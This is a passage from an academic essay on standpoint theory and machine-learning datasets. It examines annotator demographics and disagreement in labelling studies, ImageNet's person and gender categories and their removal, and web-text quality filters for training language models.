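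Labels can also change because new annotators read the language less well, misunderstand the task or click carelessly, or because the average of a small group varies by chance. The changes support Harding's claim only if they come from differences in values, or in relevant knowledge such as C's.

### Volunteers from 87 countries

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, tested two datasets. Social Chemistry contains short descriptions of actions, with judgments of how acceptable they are. Dynahate contains sentences labelled as hateful or not hateful. The method had five steps:

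1. The researchers picked 300 items from each dataset and favoured contested ones. The Social Chemistry items were marked as actions on which about half the public would agree. The Dynahate items came from rounds in which people had written implicit hate, which is harder to spot.
2. They put the items on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in studies to learn about themselves. Volunteers gave details such as their country, age and first language, then rated some of the items under much the same instructions as the original annotators.
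3. For each group, such as people who had lived longest in Latin America, the researchers averaged the ratings of each item.
4. They correlated these averages with the original labels. A correlation (r) of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.
5. They repeated the comparison with the outputs of several models, including GPT-4.

By May 2023 they had 16,299 ratings from 1,096 people in 87 countries. These are some of the correlations with the original labels:

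| Group | Social Chemistry: ratings | r | Dynahate: ratings | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 4,025 | 0.70 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 154 | 0.47 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 54 | 0.38 |
| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 234 | 0.39 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 65 | 0.39 |
| First language English | 7,338 | 0.76 | 3,622 | 0.70 |
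| Other first language | 2,157 | 0.62 | 1,020 | 0.46 |
| White (US only) | 3,102 | 0.73 | 1,831 | 0.69 |
| Black (US only) | 465 | 0.61 | 287 | 0.56 |

Models showed a similar but less regular pattern. GPT-4's judgments of acceptability had a correlation of 0.74 with those of volunteers from English-speaking countries, 0.74 with those from Confucian countries, and only 0.47 with those from Latin America. But among ethnic groups, White volunteers had the lowest correlation (0.29) with Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity service. Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets and models align best with Western, White, college-educated and younger people.

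The number of ratings gives a reason for caution. Volunteers from English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per Social Chemistry item, and those from Latin America supplied fewer than one. With 28 ratings, individual quirks mostly cancel out, but a single rating keeps all of its quirks, and this lowers the correlation even if both groups think alike. If single ratings have reliability α, the average of k ratings has reliability

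kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

and noise shrinks the correlation by the square root of this figure. As a rough value for α one can use Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, which Santy and colleagues report for each group.

White volunteers gave about 10 ratings per Social Chemistry item (α = 0.55), so their average ratings have a reliability of 0.93. Black volunteers gave about 1.6 ratings per item (α = 0.52), so theirs have a reliability of 0.63. If the two groups held exactly the same views, a correlation of 0.73 for White volunteers would imply one of about 0.60 for Black volunteers, and the actual figure was 0.61. The same calculation for Latin America gives about 0.44, and the actual figure was 0.45.

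Noise alone could have produced some of the widest gaps in the table. The published significance tests don't rule this out, because they check whether each correlation differs from zero, not whether two groups differ from each other. Still, this doesn't prove that the groups agree. A low α may reflect real differences within a group, and Baltic volunteers reached 0.73 with very few ratings.

Noise explains less of the gap between native and non-native speakers of English. Non-native volunteers gave about seven ratings per Social Chemistry item, enough for an expected correlation of about 0.70, but the actual correlation was 0.62. The rest of the gap could come from different values or from missing an idiom or an insult in English, and the study has no measure that would distinguish the two.

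Another difficulty is that the volunteers selected themselves. More than 70% of the Social Chemistry ratings came from English-speaking countries, and more than three quarters of those with a stated age came from people under 30. Someone in Cairo who takes an English-language quiz about AI morals for fun may be more like an American student than most people in Cairo are, so the study may understate differences between countries. After each answer, volunteers also saw how an AI and other people from their country had responded, which could have influenced their later answers.

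### Beliefs compared with race

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured annotators' beliefs as well as their identity, because a group's average doesn't show why its members answered as they did. In their first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. The participants then answered questions about seven attitudes, including empathy, support for the freedom to offend, and racist beliefs. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rating each post.

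Beliefs predicted the ratings much better than race did. In the first study, participants with higher scores for racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive (r = −0.51), and those who thought hate speech does harm found them more offensive (r = 0.45). Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants rated them 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. Racist beliefs therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings between participants, and race for roughly 1%.

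The researchers expected white participants to rate posts in African American English as more offensive than Black participants did, but found no significant difference between the two groups. In the second study, conservatives rated such posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The lack of a clear difference by race suggests that hiring Black annotators may not be enough to fix dialect labels. The 2019 experiment on dialect did change the labels, by changing what annotators knew about a tweet.

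Noise is a smaller problem in the first study because hundreds of people rated every post and the researchers used attention checks. Language skill is also less of a problem because all the participants were in the United States, although nobody tested how well they understood African American English. However, the link between beliefs and ratings comes partly from overlap between the questionnaire and the posts. The scale for racist beliefs measures, among other things, whether people deny racial inequality, and in one of the anti-Black posts the writer complains about not getting government benefits "just for being white". People who agree with a statement like this on a questionnaire will probably not find it offensive in a post. The correlation is good evidence that values affect labels, but its size depends on how closely the posts resemble the questionnaire.

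### A hundred raters for every conversation

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), at Google and two universities, dealt with noise in *DICES Dataset* by collecting far more ratings per item. They used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad reply. For one part of the dataset, 123 raters in the United States, recruited to balance age and race, each judged all 350 conversations. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. They also reported whether the conversation was comprehensible and on a familiar topic, which gives analysts some way to identify misunderstandings.

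The team then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering very fast or giving every conversation the same label. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) mentions that the team also treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as a warning sign. Someone checked each case by hand before removing anybody, but using disagreement this way is close to the rule under which annotator C would have lost a job. Based on the counts before and after, 14 of the 19 were men and none were Latine.

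One exchange shows why the identity of raters might matter. A person wrote "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. But Homan and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their point, and few conversations are likely to divide raters this much.

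Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, tested whether such patterns go beyond chance. They divided the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Then they shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculated the ratio each time. If random groups of the same size often produce an equally extreme ratio, the real result may be due to chance.

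In the ratings of the 350 conversations, neither age nor gender mattered on its own. A score above 1 means that members of a group agreed more with one another than with other people. Latine raters scored 1.14 and White men 1.26, but only the result for White men remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and that group had just nine raters. The White men agreed largely because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Asian women scored 0.54. A second dataset, in which about 4,300 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of social media posts, gave clearer results by region, including 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America.

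The shuffling test rules out chance much better than the correlations in *NLPositionality* do. But it can't distinguish shared values from a shared difficulty with the language or a shared misreading of the instructions, because either would also make members of a group answer alike. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully separated sincere disagreement from error and poor task design.

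Homan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to ratings that 252 people in the United States and India gave to 1,340 conversations. Race and gender had little clear effect separately but more in combination. For example, the researchers estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation as unsafe. Demographics and the phase of data collection together accounted for 28.1% of the variation in ratings, or 29.7% when the model allowed race to interact with the other factors. The phase made the largest difference, and the phases differed in their raters and partly in their conversations, so people's backgrounds must account for less than these percentages suggest.

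The comparison closest to Harding's argument may be between the crowd and the company's own safety experts, who also write the guidelines for raters. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of the 350 conversations. When they differed, the crowd was usually more lenient. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. The experts may have held different values or simply known the policy better. The majority label also hides any minority view within the crowd.

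### The answers that raters can choose from

These studies date from 2021 to 2023, and most concerned labels for harmful text. Companies now also train chatbots on preference datasets, in which people compare several answers to a prompt and pick the best or rate each one. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 models and rated their answers, with no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The participants came from 75 countries, but *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalised models, notes that they were disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking.

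In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found another problem, in the answers themselves, that a broader group of raters would not have solved. Suppose a grieving person wants comfort that draws on their faith. If all four answers offered are secular, we can't learn this preference from their choice.

Zhang and colleagues used language models to write answers to everyday prompts, then curated them by hand so that each set of answers varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between these answers and a standard one from Meta's Llama model. They also had 21 models answer the same prompts freely. People's preferences varied widely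 within every country, while the models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people had scores within the models' range.

This percentage probably overstates how far models are from people. Each person's score rests on a handful of choices per dimension, so careless answers would also spread the scores out. Most people scored near the middle, and some of the other 59% may have wanted a balanced answer rather than a traditional one. The finding about the models doesn't depend on this. When the researchers took four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. When they asked it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

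They then tested what models could learn from each kind of answer. They had GPT-4o pick whichever answer to each PRISM prompt better fitted a given value, and fine-tuned Llama models on its choices. Models trained on PRISM's original answers did little better than chance at expressing the value, while those trained on the more varied answers beat the untrained versions about 70% to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o also judged the results, the experiment shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but doesn't show whether people would be happier with the models.

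The team used these more varied answers to build and release a dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and about two thirds are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so users of the dataset can see where people disagreed. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset for training models on the values of particular countries, also criticises PRISM for its Western slant.

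In Harding's terms, the shared assumption was that a few answers from leading models cover what people might want. Each PRISM participant could choose freely, but only among answers that reflected similar values, so recruiting more people would not have revealed the assumption. Zhang and colleagues found it by showing people kinds of answers that the models rarely gave by default. Their choice of two dimensions may also leave out something that other people care about.

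### Datasets that keep disagreement

Merging annotators' labels can undo much of the benefit of recruiting different people, and some dataset makers now publish every annotator's answer. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the preference dataset HelpSteer2 originally gave only the average of five annotators' scores but now includes each score. The same paper reports evidence that training on merged preferences rewards a model for being decisive whether or not people agreed about the answer.

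Researchers who keep annotators' separate labels call their approach perspectivist. They can point to evidence that disagreement among annotators is more than random error. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in several Arabic dialects, cites an earlier finding that people continue to disagree about whether one sentence implies another even when researchers collect more ratings.

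Keeping annotators' disagreement in the labels can also help a model find cases that the majority misses. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) is about enthymemes, arguments that leave a step unstated. Annotators disagree most about the implicit ones, so a majority vote tends to label them as non-enthymemes. A model trained on majority labels found 60.8% of the implicit cases in the test data, and a model trained on the spread of annotators' answers found 70.6%. The two models also had different training objectives, which may explain part of the improvement.

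These datasets still don't show by themselves whose disagreement matters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, notes that few earlier datasets of this kind reported who the annotators were, although more such data has appeared since 2024. It also distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't separate insight from prejudice, because both can be systematic. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, annotators with racist beliefs disagreed with the others in a consistent way, and a good perspectivist model would learn to predict their labels too.

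### Groups, standpoints and the question asked

Most of these studies sort people by country, race, gender or age, which are easy to record. Belonging to one of these groups doesn't give someone a standpoint in Harding's sense, which is a critical view that people have to work out. A volunteer who rates 25 actions in a few minutes gives a first reaction. Averaging the reactions of everyone in a country also gives most weight to common opinions, and a critical view may be rare even among the people whose lives it starts from.

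The results give practical reasons for the same doubt. In the chatbot study, Asian women agreed more with outsiders than with one another, and in the toxicity study, race explained far less than beliefs did. Santy and colleagues suggest that attitudes might capture a person's position better than demographics do. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) moves in this direction by predicting annotators' labels from their previous labelling, without demographic information. But past labels don't show what an annotator was thinking, and Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, prefer to ask annotators which parts of their background mattered.

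Comparing demographic groups is still useful for finding problems. If Black and White raters differ sharply over a reply about lynching, someone should find out why, even if neither group has a single view. But deciding which label is better takes further evidence about what the words mean and whom they affect.

Re-labelling also leaves the original question unchanged. *NLPositionality* had to keep the tasks almost the same, since otherwise a different label might only have reflected a different question. Apart from adding an optional comment, its volunteers could therefore only label a sentence "hate speech", "not hate speech" or "not sure". Someone who receives abuse every day might think it more important to know whether a message is part of an organised campaign, but their ratings can't add that label, however many such people take part.

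The chatbot study has a similar limit. Its safety questions ask what is wrong with a reply, and one possible fault is engaging with a controversial political topic. They don't ask whether avoiding the topic would have been worse. Combining the answers also hides differences, because a rater who objects to a slur and a rater who objects to a political opinion both count as "unsafe" responses. PRISM and Community Alignment give participants more freedom by letting them write their own prompts, and Community Alignment also includes participants' reasons for 44% of the comparisons. In both datasets, models still write the answers that participants choose from.

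New annotators can't label items that the dataset's makers never collected. Santy and colleagues give the example of "presstitute", an insult used in India that a toxicity system built from American material may fail to detect. If the word isn't in the dataset, Indian volunteers could agree with every label and it would still be missing.

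## Person and gender categories in image datasets

Volunteers who re-label a dataset have to use its categories, so their answers can't show whether those categories were sensible. To question the categories, researchers have to find out where they came from. ImageNet is a well-documented case. Its makers took its categories of people from a dictionary, kept them online for about ten years and then removed most of them.

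### A dictionary as a list of categories

ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller developed in the 1980s. WordNet groups synonyms into sets, one for each concept, and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, with "greyhound" under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) describes how ImageNet's makers entered WordNet's nouns into several image search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the pictures that showed each concept. The version released in 2011 had about 14 million images in 21,841 categories, 2,832 of which described people.

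There were good reasons to borrow WordNet's list. Computer vision researchers hadn't written it, so nobody could accuse them of choosing categories that suited their algorithms or opinions. It covered far more of the world than a small team could list by hand. ImageNet's main predecessor, PASCAL VOC, had only 20 categories. Anyone could also look up what a WordNet category meant. Other datasets borrowed from WordNet too, including Tiny Images, an earlier collection, and ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional models. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) calls WordNet "a natural answer" to the question of which concepts to include, though it rejects most of WordNet's categories for people.

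But a dictionary has to include insults, because people use them, and many of its nouns name things that nobody can see. In 2009 ImageNet's makers removed every set of synonyms whose WordNet definition contained a word such as "offensive" or "slur". This missed the insults that WordNet's compilers hadn't marked as insults. For concepts that are hard to see, ImageNet's makers required more workers to agree before they accepted a picture.

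Yang and colleagues explain why the extra agreement didn't help. For example, you often can't tell from a photograph whether someone is Bahamian, but a search engine will return the most distinctive pictures for that category, such as people in traditional Bahamian costume. A worker asked whether one of these shows a Bahamian will probably say yes, and so will the next. The picture enters the dataset with high agreement, and a model trained on it may learn to recognise a costume.

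Testing a model doesn't expose the mistake either, because a model can score well by telling one group of pictures from another, whether or not the label describes them. Yang and colleagues trained a network to sort pictures into 143 of the person categories, and compared its accuracy with ratings of how easily people could picture each category. The network was more accurate on the easily pictured categories (63.8%) than on the others (53.0%), but the link was weak (r = 0.23). It reached 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. The search engines had returned pictures of ancient artefacts for that category, some with no person in them, and these looked unlike anything in the other categories.

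### What the critics found

For years, few researchers looked at ImageNet's person categories. The yearly competition that made the dataset famous used only 1,000 categories, and just three of them described people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Engineers could therefore compare their models without using the other person categories.

The scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen examined ImageNet's full set of person categories in *Excavating AI* (2019). Alongside occupations and nationalities, they found "debtor", "snob", "kleptomaniac" and "bad person", as well as racist and misogynistic slurs. A child in sunglasses was labeled "failure, loser", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane was labeled "snob". Assistant and associate professors had separate categories, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank. The hierarchy also contained assumptions.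 It listed only male and female bodies under "adult body", and it placed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", which was itself under "sensualist".

Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on the person categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Anyone could upload a photograph and see which label the model gave them. This showed the categories to the people they described, who had never had a say in them.

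These examples are striking, but Crawford and Paglen picked them, and ImageNet Roulette had to choose a label from the same list even when none fit well. A reply, *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), objects that they treat very different datasets as a single kind of thing. That is a fair criticism of their wider argument, which also covers photographs of ten Japanese women acting out facial expressions in a laboratory, and these have little in common with holiday photographs copied from the web. The objection doesn't affect what Crawford and Paglen found in ImageNet.

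In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) looked at other datasets that had borrowed from WordNet. Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million pictures, had filed photographs under slurs. Its makers withdrew it after the press reported this. In a statement quoted in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), they explained that the collection was so large and its images so small that people had trouble recognising what was in them. Size can make a dataset look neutral, but here it also stopped anyone from checking the pictures. Prabhu and Birhane found that a third dataset, Tencent ML-Images, still used at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's own team had by then rejected.

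### What the ImageNet team removed

Yang and colleagues, who carried out that clean-up, include three of ImageNet's creators. They had 12 graduate students in their department mark each person category as safe, sensitive or offensive. "Sensitive" meant that a label could hurt if applied wrongly, as with religion or sexual orientation. The team told the students to flag a category if they could think of any reason not to include it. The team then asked crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily they could picture each remaining category, and flagged those with an average below 4. The 2021 release of ImageNet left out every category flagged in either step.

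| Person categories | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2011 release | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Removed as offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Removed as hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left in the 2021 release | 158 | 133,697 |

Crawford and Paglen had shown the problem through examples. ImageNet's own team measured its extent, judging more than half of the person categories unsafe and keeping only about 6%.

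Both tests have weaknesses. Twelve students from one department are a narrow panel, although they came from four countries and the instructions made them cautious. The ratings of mental pictures come from psycholinguistics, where researchers use them to study words, and they don't quite measure what a vision dataset needs. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, although a photograph can't show whose daughter someone is. Yang and colleagues noticed this and suggested that some raters had pictured their own daughters. They kept the measure because it was well established, and WordNet had been used partly for the same reason.

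Luccioni and Crawford found further problems in the 2021 release. It still has categories for "friend" and "stranger", which depend on who is looking. All the pictures of rappers show Black men. More than 25,000 images from deleted categories remain under other labels, because many images had more than one. Luccioni and Crawford conclude that nobody should label people's identities from pictures, since this assumes that identity is fixed and visible. Their argument is convincing for "stranger" but less so for "skier" or "trumpeter", where the picture shows what the person is doing. Yang and colleagues themselves wonder whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball", which would describe only what the camera recorded.

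### Genealogy as a way to find assumptions

Inspecting the finished categories can show that some are bad, but it can't explain why a capable team accepted them. To explain this, Denton, Hanna and colleagues proposed a genealogy of datasets in *Bringing the People Back In* (2020) and carried it out for ImageNet in *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021). They adapt this method from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. A genealogist traces how a practice that now seems natural came about, and looks for the moment when people could still have chosen differently.

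Denton and colleagues read papers, slides, talks and news reports, most of them by or about ImageNet's creators, and noted what the creators justified and what they took for granted. In one story, the linguist Christiane Fellbaum met Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, and told her about an abandoned plan to find one illustrative picture for every concept in WordNet. Li decided to collect a large number of pictures for each concept instead. A picture in a dictionary helps a reader who also has the definition, but a model that learns from pictures and category names is given no definition. Someone could have asked at this point which nouns a picture can define. According to Denton and colleagues, the papers on ImageNet contain little explanation or defense of the link between WordNet's nouns and the images.

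Li's team took longer to decide who would label ImageNet's pictures. They first hired undergraduates, then calculated that the work would take 19 years. They also considered letting an algorithm do much of the sorting, but this would have limited the labels to what machines could already recognise. Mechanical Turk solved both problems. In the texts that Denton and colleagues read, the creators compare these options by cost, speed and quality, and don't ask whether different people might see different things in a picture. In one talk, Li described a student who had summed up a photograph after a glimpse, and told the audience that the student was "not special". Denton and colleagues see ImageNet as a case of Haraway's god trick, because its makers treated a particular way of seeing as everyone's. Li's remark is reasonable for a picture of a dog, but much less so when the label is "debtor".

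The genealogy helps identify the hidden assumption, which is that a noun for a kind of person names something a photograph can show. ImageNet's makers said openly that they used WordNet, but they didn't state this assumption. Tiny Images and Tencent ML-Images relied on it too. A competent team could have rejected it, as Yang and colleagues largely did later, removing 1,081 categories with more than 440,000 images. The assumption therefore meets all four conditions of the working test.

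The method has limits too. Some of the talks date from 2017 and 2019, when ImageNet was already a success, and people tend to simplify the history of successful projects. The creators may have discussed doubts that they never published. Denton and colleagues also had almost nothing written by the annotators. A genealogist can show that another choice was possible, but not that it would have produced a better dataset.

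### Race and gender labels for faces

Face datasets use far fewer categories than ImageNet, and engineers rely on them more directly when they build systems that guess a person's gender or race. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) is a study of how image databases for facial analysis define race and gender. The study found that the databases generally present these categories as beyond dispute, according to a summary in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020).

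Four sets of labels show where dataset makers agree and disagree. Crawford and Paglen describe UTKFace, a University of Tennessee dataset of more than 20,000 faces, and Diversity in Faces, which IBM built after critics showed that IBM's software often failed on darker skin. Yang and colleagues labelled ImageNet's remaining pictures of people to find out which groups were missing. Miceli and colleagues watched annotators in Sofia label photographs for a client.

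| Dataset | Gender or sex | Race, ethnicity or skin |
|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | male, female | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Others |
| Diversity in Faces | male, female | skin tone, with measurements of the face and skull |
| ImageNet analysis | male, female, unsure | light, medium or dark skin |
| Sofia project | male, female | Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino, Afroamerican |

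No two datasets have the same entry in the last column, so readers can see that the makers had to choose. The entries in the middle column vary much less, which gives readers less reason to ask about the choice, as we would expect from Harding's account of weak objectivity. Race labels may also be becoming more uniform. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) reports that a standard racial classification scheme has emerged in computer vision. If more teams adopt it, their datasets will be easier to compare, but fewer people will notice that somebody chose the categories.

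Yang and colleagues wrote that people debate whether gender can be sorted into categories at all, and said that their choice of labels followed earlier studies. Their "unsure" label covered both unclear pictures and people whose gender expression doesn't fit the other two labels. It was most common in pictures of scuba divers in masks and of births, where 58.2% of images received it because newborns give few clues to their gender. Because the label groups babies, divers and non-binary people together, researchers can't use it to measure how well the dataset represents any of them.

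The team asked crowdworkers to label people by gender, even though its earlier instructions for removing categories had listed "Woman" and "Transgender" as examples of sensitive labels. It had a good reason, because without some categories it couldn't have reported that women were under-represented, or that on average only 6.2% of the labels for skin colour were "dark". It decided not to publish the labels for individual pictures, because a wrong label could distress the person shown.

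*Facing Identity* (2024) describes Giggle, a social app that used face recognition to decide whether someone was a woman before letting her in. Its makers treated one view of what women look like as an objective test. Women whom the software rejected would have been well placed to see this problem, but they would have had no access to the app.

### Who chooses the categories

Miceli and colleagues studied how such labels get into commercial datasets. They spent several weeks at two annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and interviewed 24 people, including managers and engineers at other companies.

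The client for the Sofia project wanted to train a face recognition model for mobile phones. It emailed instructions that listed two sexes, four age groups and the seven ethnicities in the table. Nearly all of the company's annotators were refugees from the Middle East, but the list of ethnicities had no Middle Eastern option. The annotator who managed the project found the work easy and said nobody had asked him a question about it. The company's founder said annotators asked the client when they were unsure, and that "we usually obey everything that they say". An intern suspected that clients preferred a company that didn't ask too many questions.

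In Buenos Aires, one team could invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station. The annotators weren't used to so much freedom and worried about what the client expected. A quality analyst explained that the team tried to guess what the client would value most, so the client's probable wishes still guided the work. Miceli and colleagues conclude that researchers have focused too much on annotators' personal biases and too little on the people who give them instructions.

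The evidence comes mainly from two companies. Many of the annotators in Sofia spoke limited English and gave simple answers, and they may not have wanted to criticise a client in front of a visitor, so an answer like "It's easy" could mean several things. But annotators in Buenos Aires, who spoke to the researchers in their own language, also passed questions up to managers and clients, and managers at three larger companies described similar layers of control.

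If clients and managers set the categories, hiring a more varied group of annotators will change little. Suppose that 2 of every 100 people in a set of photographs are neither male nor female, and annotators can choose only between those two labels. At least 2% of the gender labels will be wrong, whoever assigns them, even if the annotators agree perfectly (a kappa of 1). Varied annotators may correct mistakes within the categories, such as a misjudged age, but only someone with authority over the list of categories can change it.

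Miceli and colleagues propose that dataset makers document whose reasoning shaped the categories and who settled disagreements. This would help later users see how the categories were chosen, but it wouldn't give annotators any power over that choice. Adding a third gender option wouldn't be enough either, because annotators would still be guessing gender from a face. Luccioni and Crawford point to Casual Conversations, a dataset whose makers paid participants and asked them for their own age and gender. This is slower than collecting pictures from the web, but at least the people pictured provide the labels.

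### A convention that insiders questioned

Computer vision researchers have also criticised ImageNet's rule of one label per image. Luccioni and Crawford summarise two studies from 2020. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues found that the original instructions, which told workers to ignore any other objects in a picture, had left many pictures with several correct labels. Lucas Beyer and colleagues found groups of images that nobody could tell apart but that had different labels. They concluded that many recent gains in accuracy reflected quirks of the dataset rather than better methods. They then collected new labels for the competition's validation images and allowed more than one per picture.

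A year earlier, Benjamin Recht and colleagues had built ImageNetV2, the careful replication whose results depended on the agreement threshold. They kept the rule of one label per image. Models scored lower on the 10,000 new images, an important finding, but comparing two versions that both followed the one-label rule couldn't reveal a fault in that rule. This fits Harding's account of what repetition misses. Recht and colleagues had good reason to keep the rule, since they wanted to know whether models would do as well on new pictures, and changing the labelling method would have made the answer unclear.

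The work of Tsipras and Beyer fits the idea of strong objectivity less well. They and their co-authors were computer vision researchers, and they used the field's ordinary methods to identify the convention of giving each image a single label, which their colleagues had followed for about ten years. It probably helped that the convention affected accuracy scores, which the field already cared about. As models improved, more of their remaining "errors" would have been sensible answers that the single label didn't allow, and anyone trying to raise a score could notice them. Nobody could notice the category "debtor" this way, because the competition never used it. A field may correct assumptions that distort its own measurements much faster than those that mainly affect other people.

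Credit for removing the person categories is harder to assign. Denton and colleagues note that ImageNet's creators removed about half of the pictures of people five days after ImageNet Roulette appeared, which suggests that public pressure worked. But Yang and colleagues state that they began their project on their own initiative in autumn 2018 and submitted their paper in August 2019, a month before *Excavating AI* came out. They also mention that people had already reported abusive categories. Crawford and Paglen thank one of Yang's co-authors in their essay, so the two groups had been in contact. When the removal became public, Crawford and Paglen welcomed it in a statement printed in The Art Newspaper (2019) but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would solve the deeper problems.

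Publishing a better dataset doesn't mean people will use it. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models in a popular online library, all trained on some version of the full ImageNet. Only one used the cleaned 2021 release, which was free and official, although 20 of the models were newer than that release. Another 38 were trained on Google's and Microsoft's own copies of the older version. By contrast, many researchers now report results on Beyer's improved labels alongside the original ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because testing a model on new labels takes little computation, while changing its training data means training it again. The harm from using the older version is also uncertain, since engineers often adapt these models to other tasks, after which they no longer produce the old labels.

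Newer datasets often pair images with text from the web, so they have no fixed list of categories to inspect. Luccioni and Crawford recommend starting with automatic tools that search such data for specific kinds of harmful content. These tools can find slurs in a collection too large for people to read. They are less likely to find a caption that calls a stranger a snob, unless someone has already decided that such captions are a problem.

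## Quality filters that decide which web text a language model learns from

Language models learn mostly from web pages, which come without labels or a list of categories, but somebody still has to decide which pages to include. The usual source is Common Crawl, a public archive that contains spam, garbled text and many copies of the same legal notices. It has too many pages for people to sort, so engineers choose among them with rules and classifiers, which they call quality filtering. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that developers often keep their methods secret, so most of the evidence comes from datasets whose makers published theirs.

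### How a quality filter works

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe how engineers usually build a filter:

1. They choose a fairly small set of reference texts that they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles.
2. They convert each reference text, and an equal number of ordinary web pages, into a list of numbers that represents its wording and content.
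3. They train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. They run the classifier on the web pages. Each page gets a score between 0 and 1, which is the classifier's estimate of how likely the page is to be a reference text.
5. They keep the pages that score above a threshold, for example the top 10%.

None of these steps defines quality. The classifier learns only how the reference texts differ from the rest of the web. If it does this perfectly, the score of a page x is

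s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is how common such pages are among the reference texts and p_web(x) is how common they are on the web. Suppose personal stories make up 2% of the reference texts and 8% of web pages, and the classifier can't tell one personal story from another. Every personal story then scores 0.2, however well someone wrote it. Encyclopedia entries that make up 4% of the reference texts and 1% of the web all score 0.8, including the inaccurate ones.

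People therefore judge quality mainly when they pick the reference texts and when they set the threshold. Testing the classifier on new examples won't reveal a bad choice of reference texts, because the test only measures how well the classifier recognises texts similar to the ones its makers picked.

### The GPT-3 filter and school newspapers

To choose web pages for training GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI scored them by how closely they resembled reference texts, which were Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It also let some low-scoring pages through at random. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description, using public versions of the same kinds of text. Their classifier distinguished reference texts from ordinary web pages with 92% accuracy.

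To find out whose writing the filter would keep, the researchers needed texts of one kind from many different places. They collected 910,000 articles published by 1,410 American high school newspapers between 2010 and 2019, and used each school's ZIP code to find census data about its area. They then averaged the filter's scores for each school and fitted a regression to 968 schools to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

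Schools scored higher if they were larger or in more urban, educated or expensive areas. Each effect was small. The average score was about 1 percentage point higher for each 14-point increase in the urban share of the county's population, each 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree, or each doubling of home prices. Combined, these estimates imply that a school in an entirely urban county where 60% of local adults have degrees would score about 12 points more than one in an entirely rural county where 15% do and homes cost a quarter as much. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so many schools don't fit the pattern.

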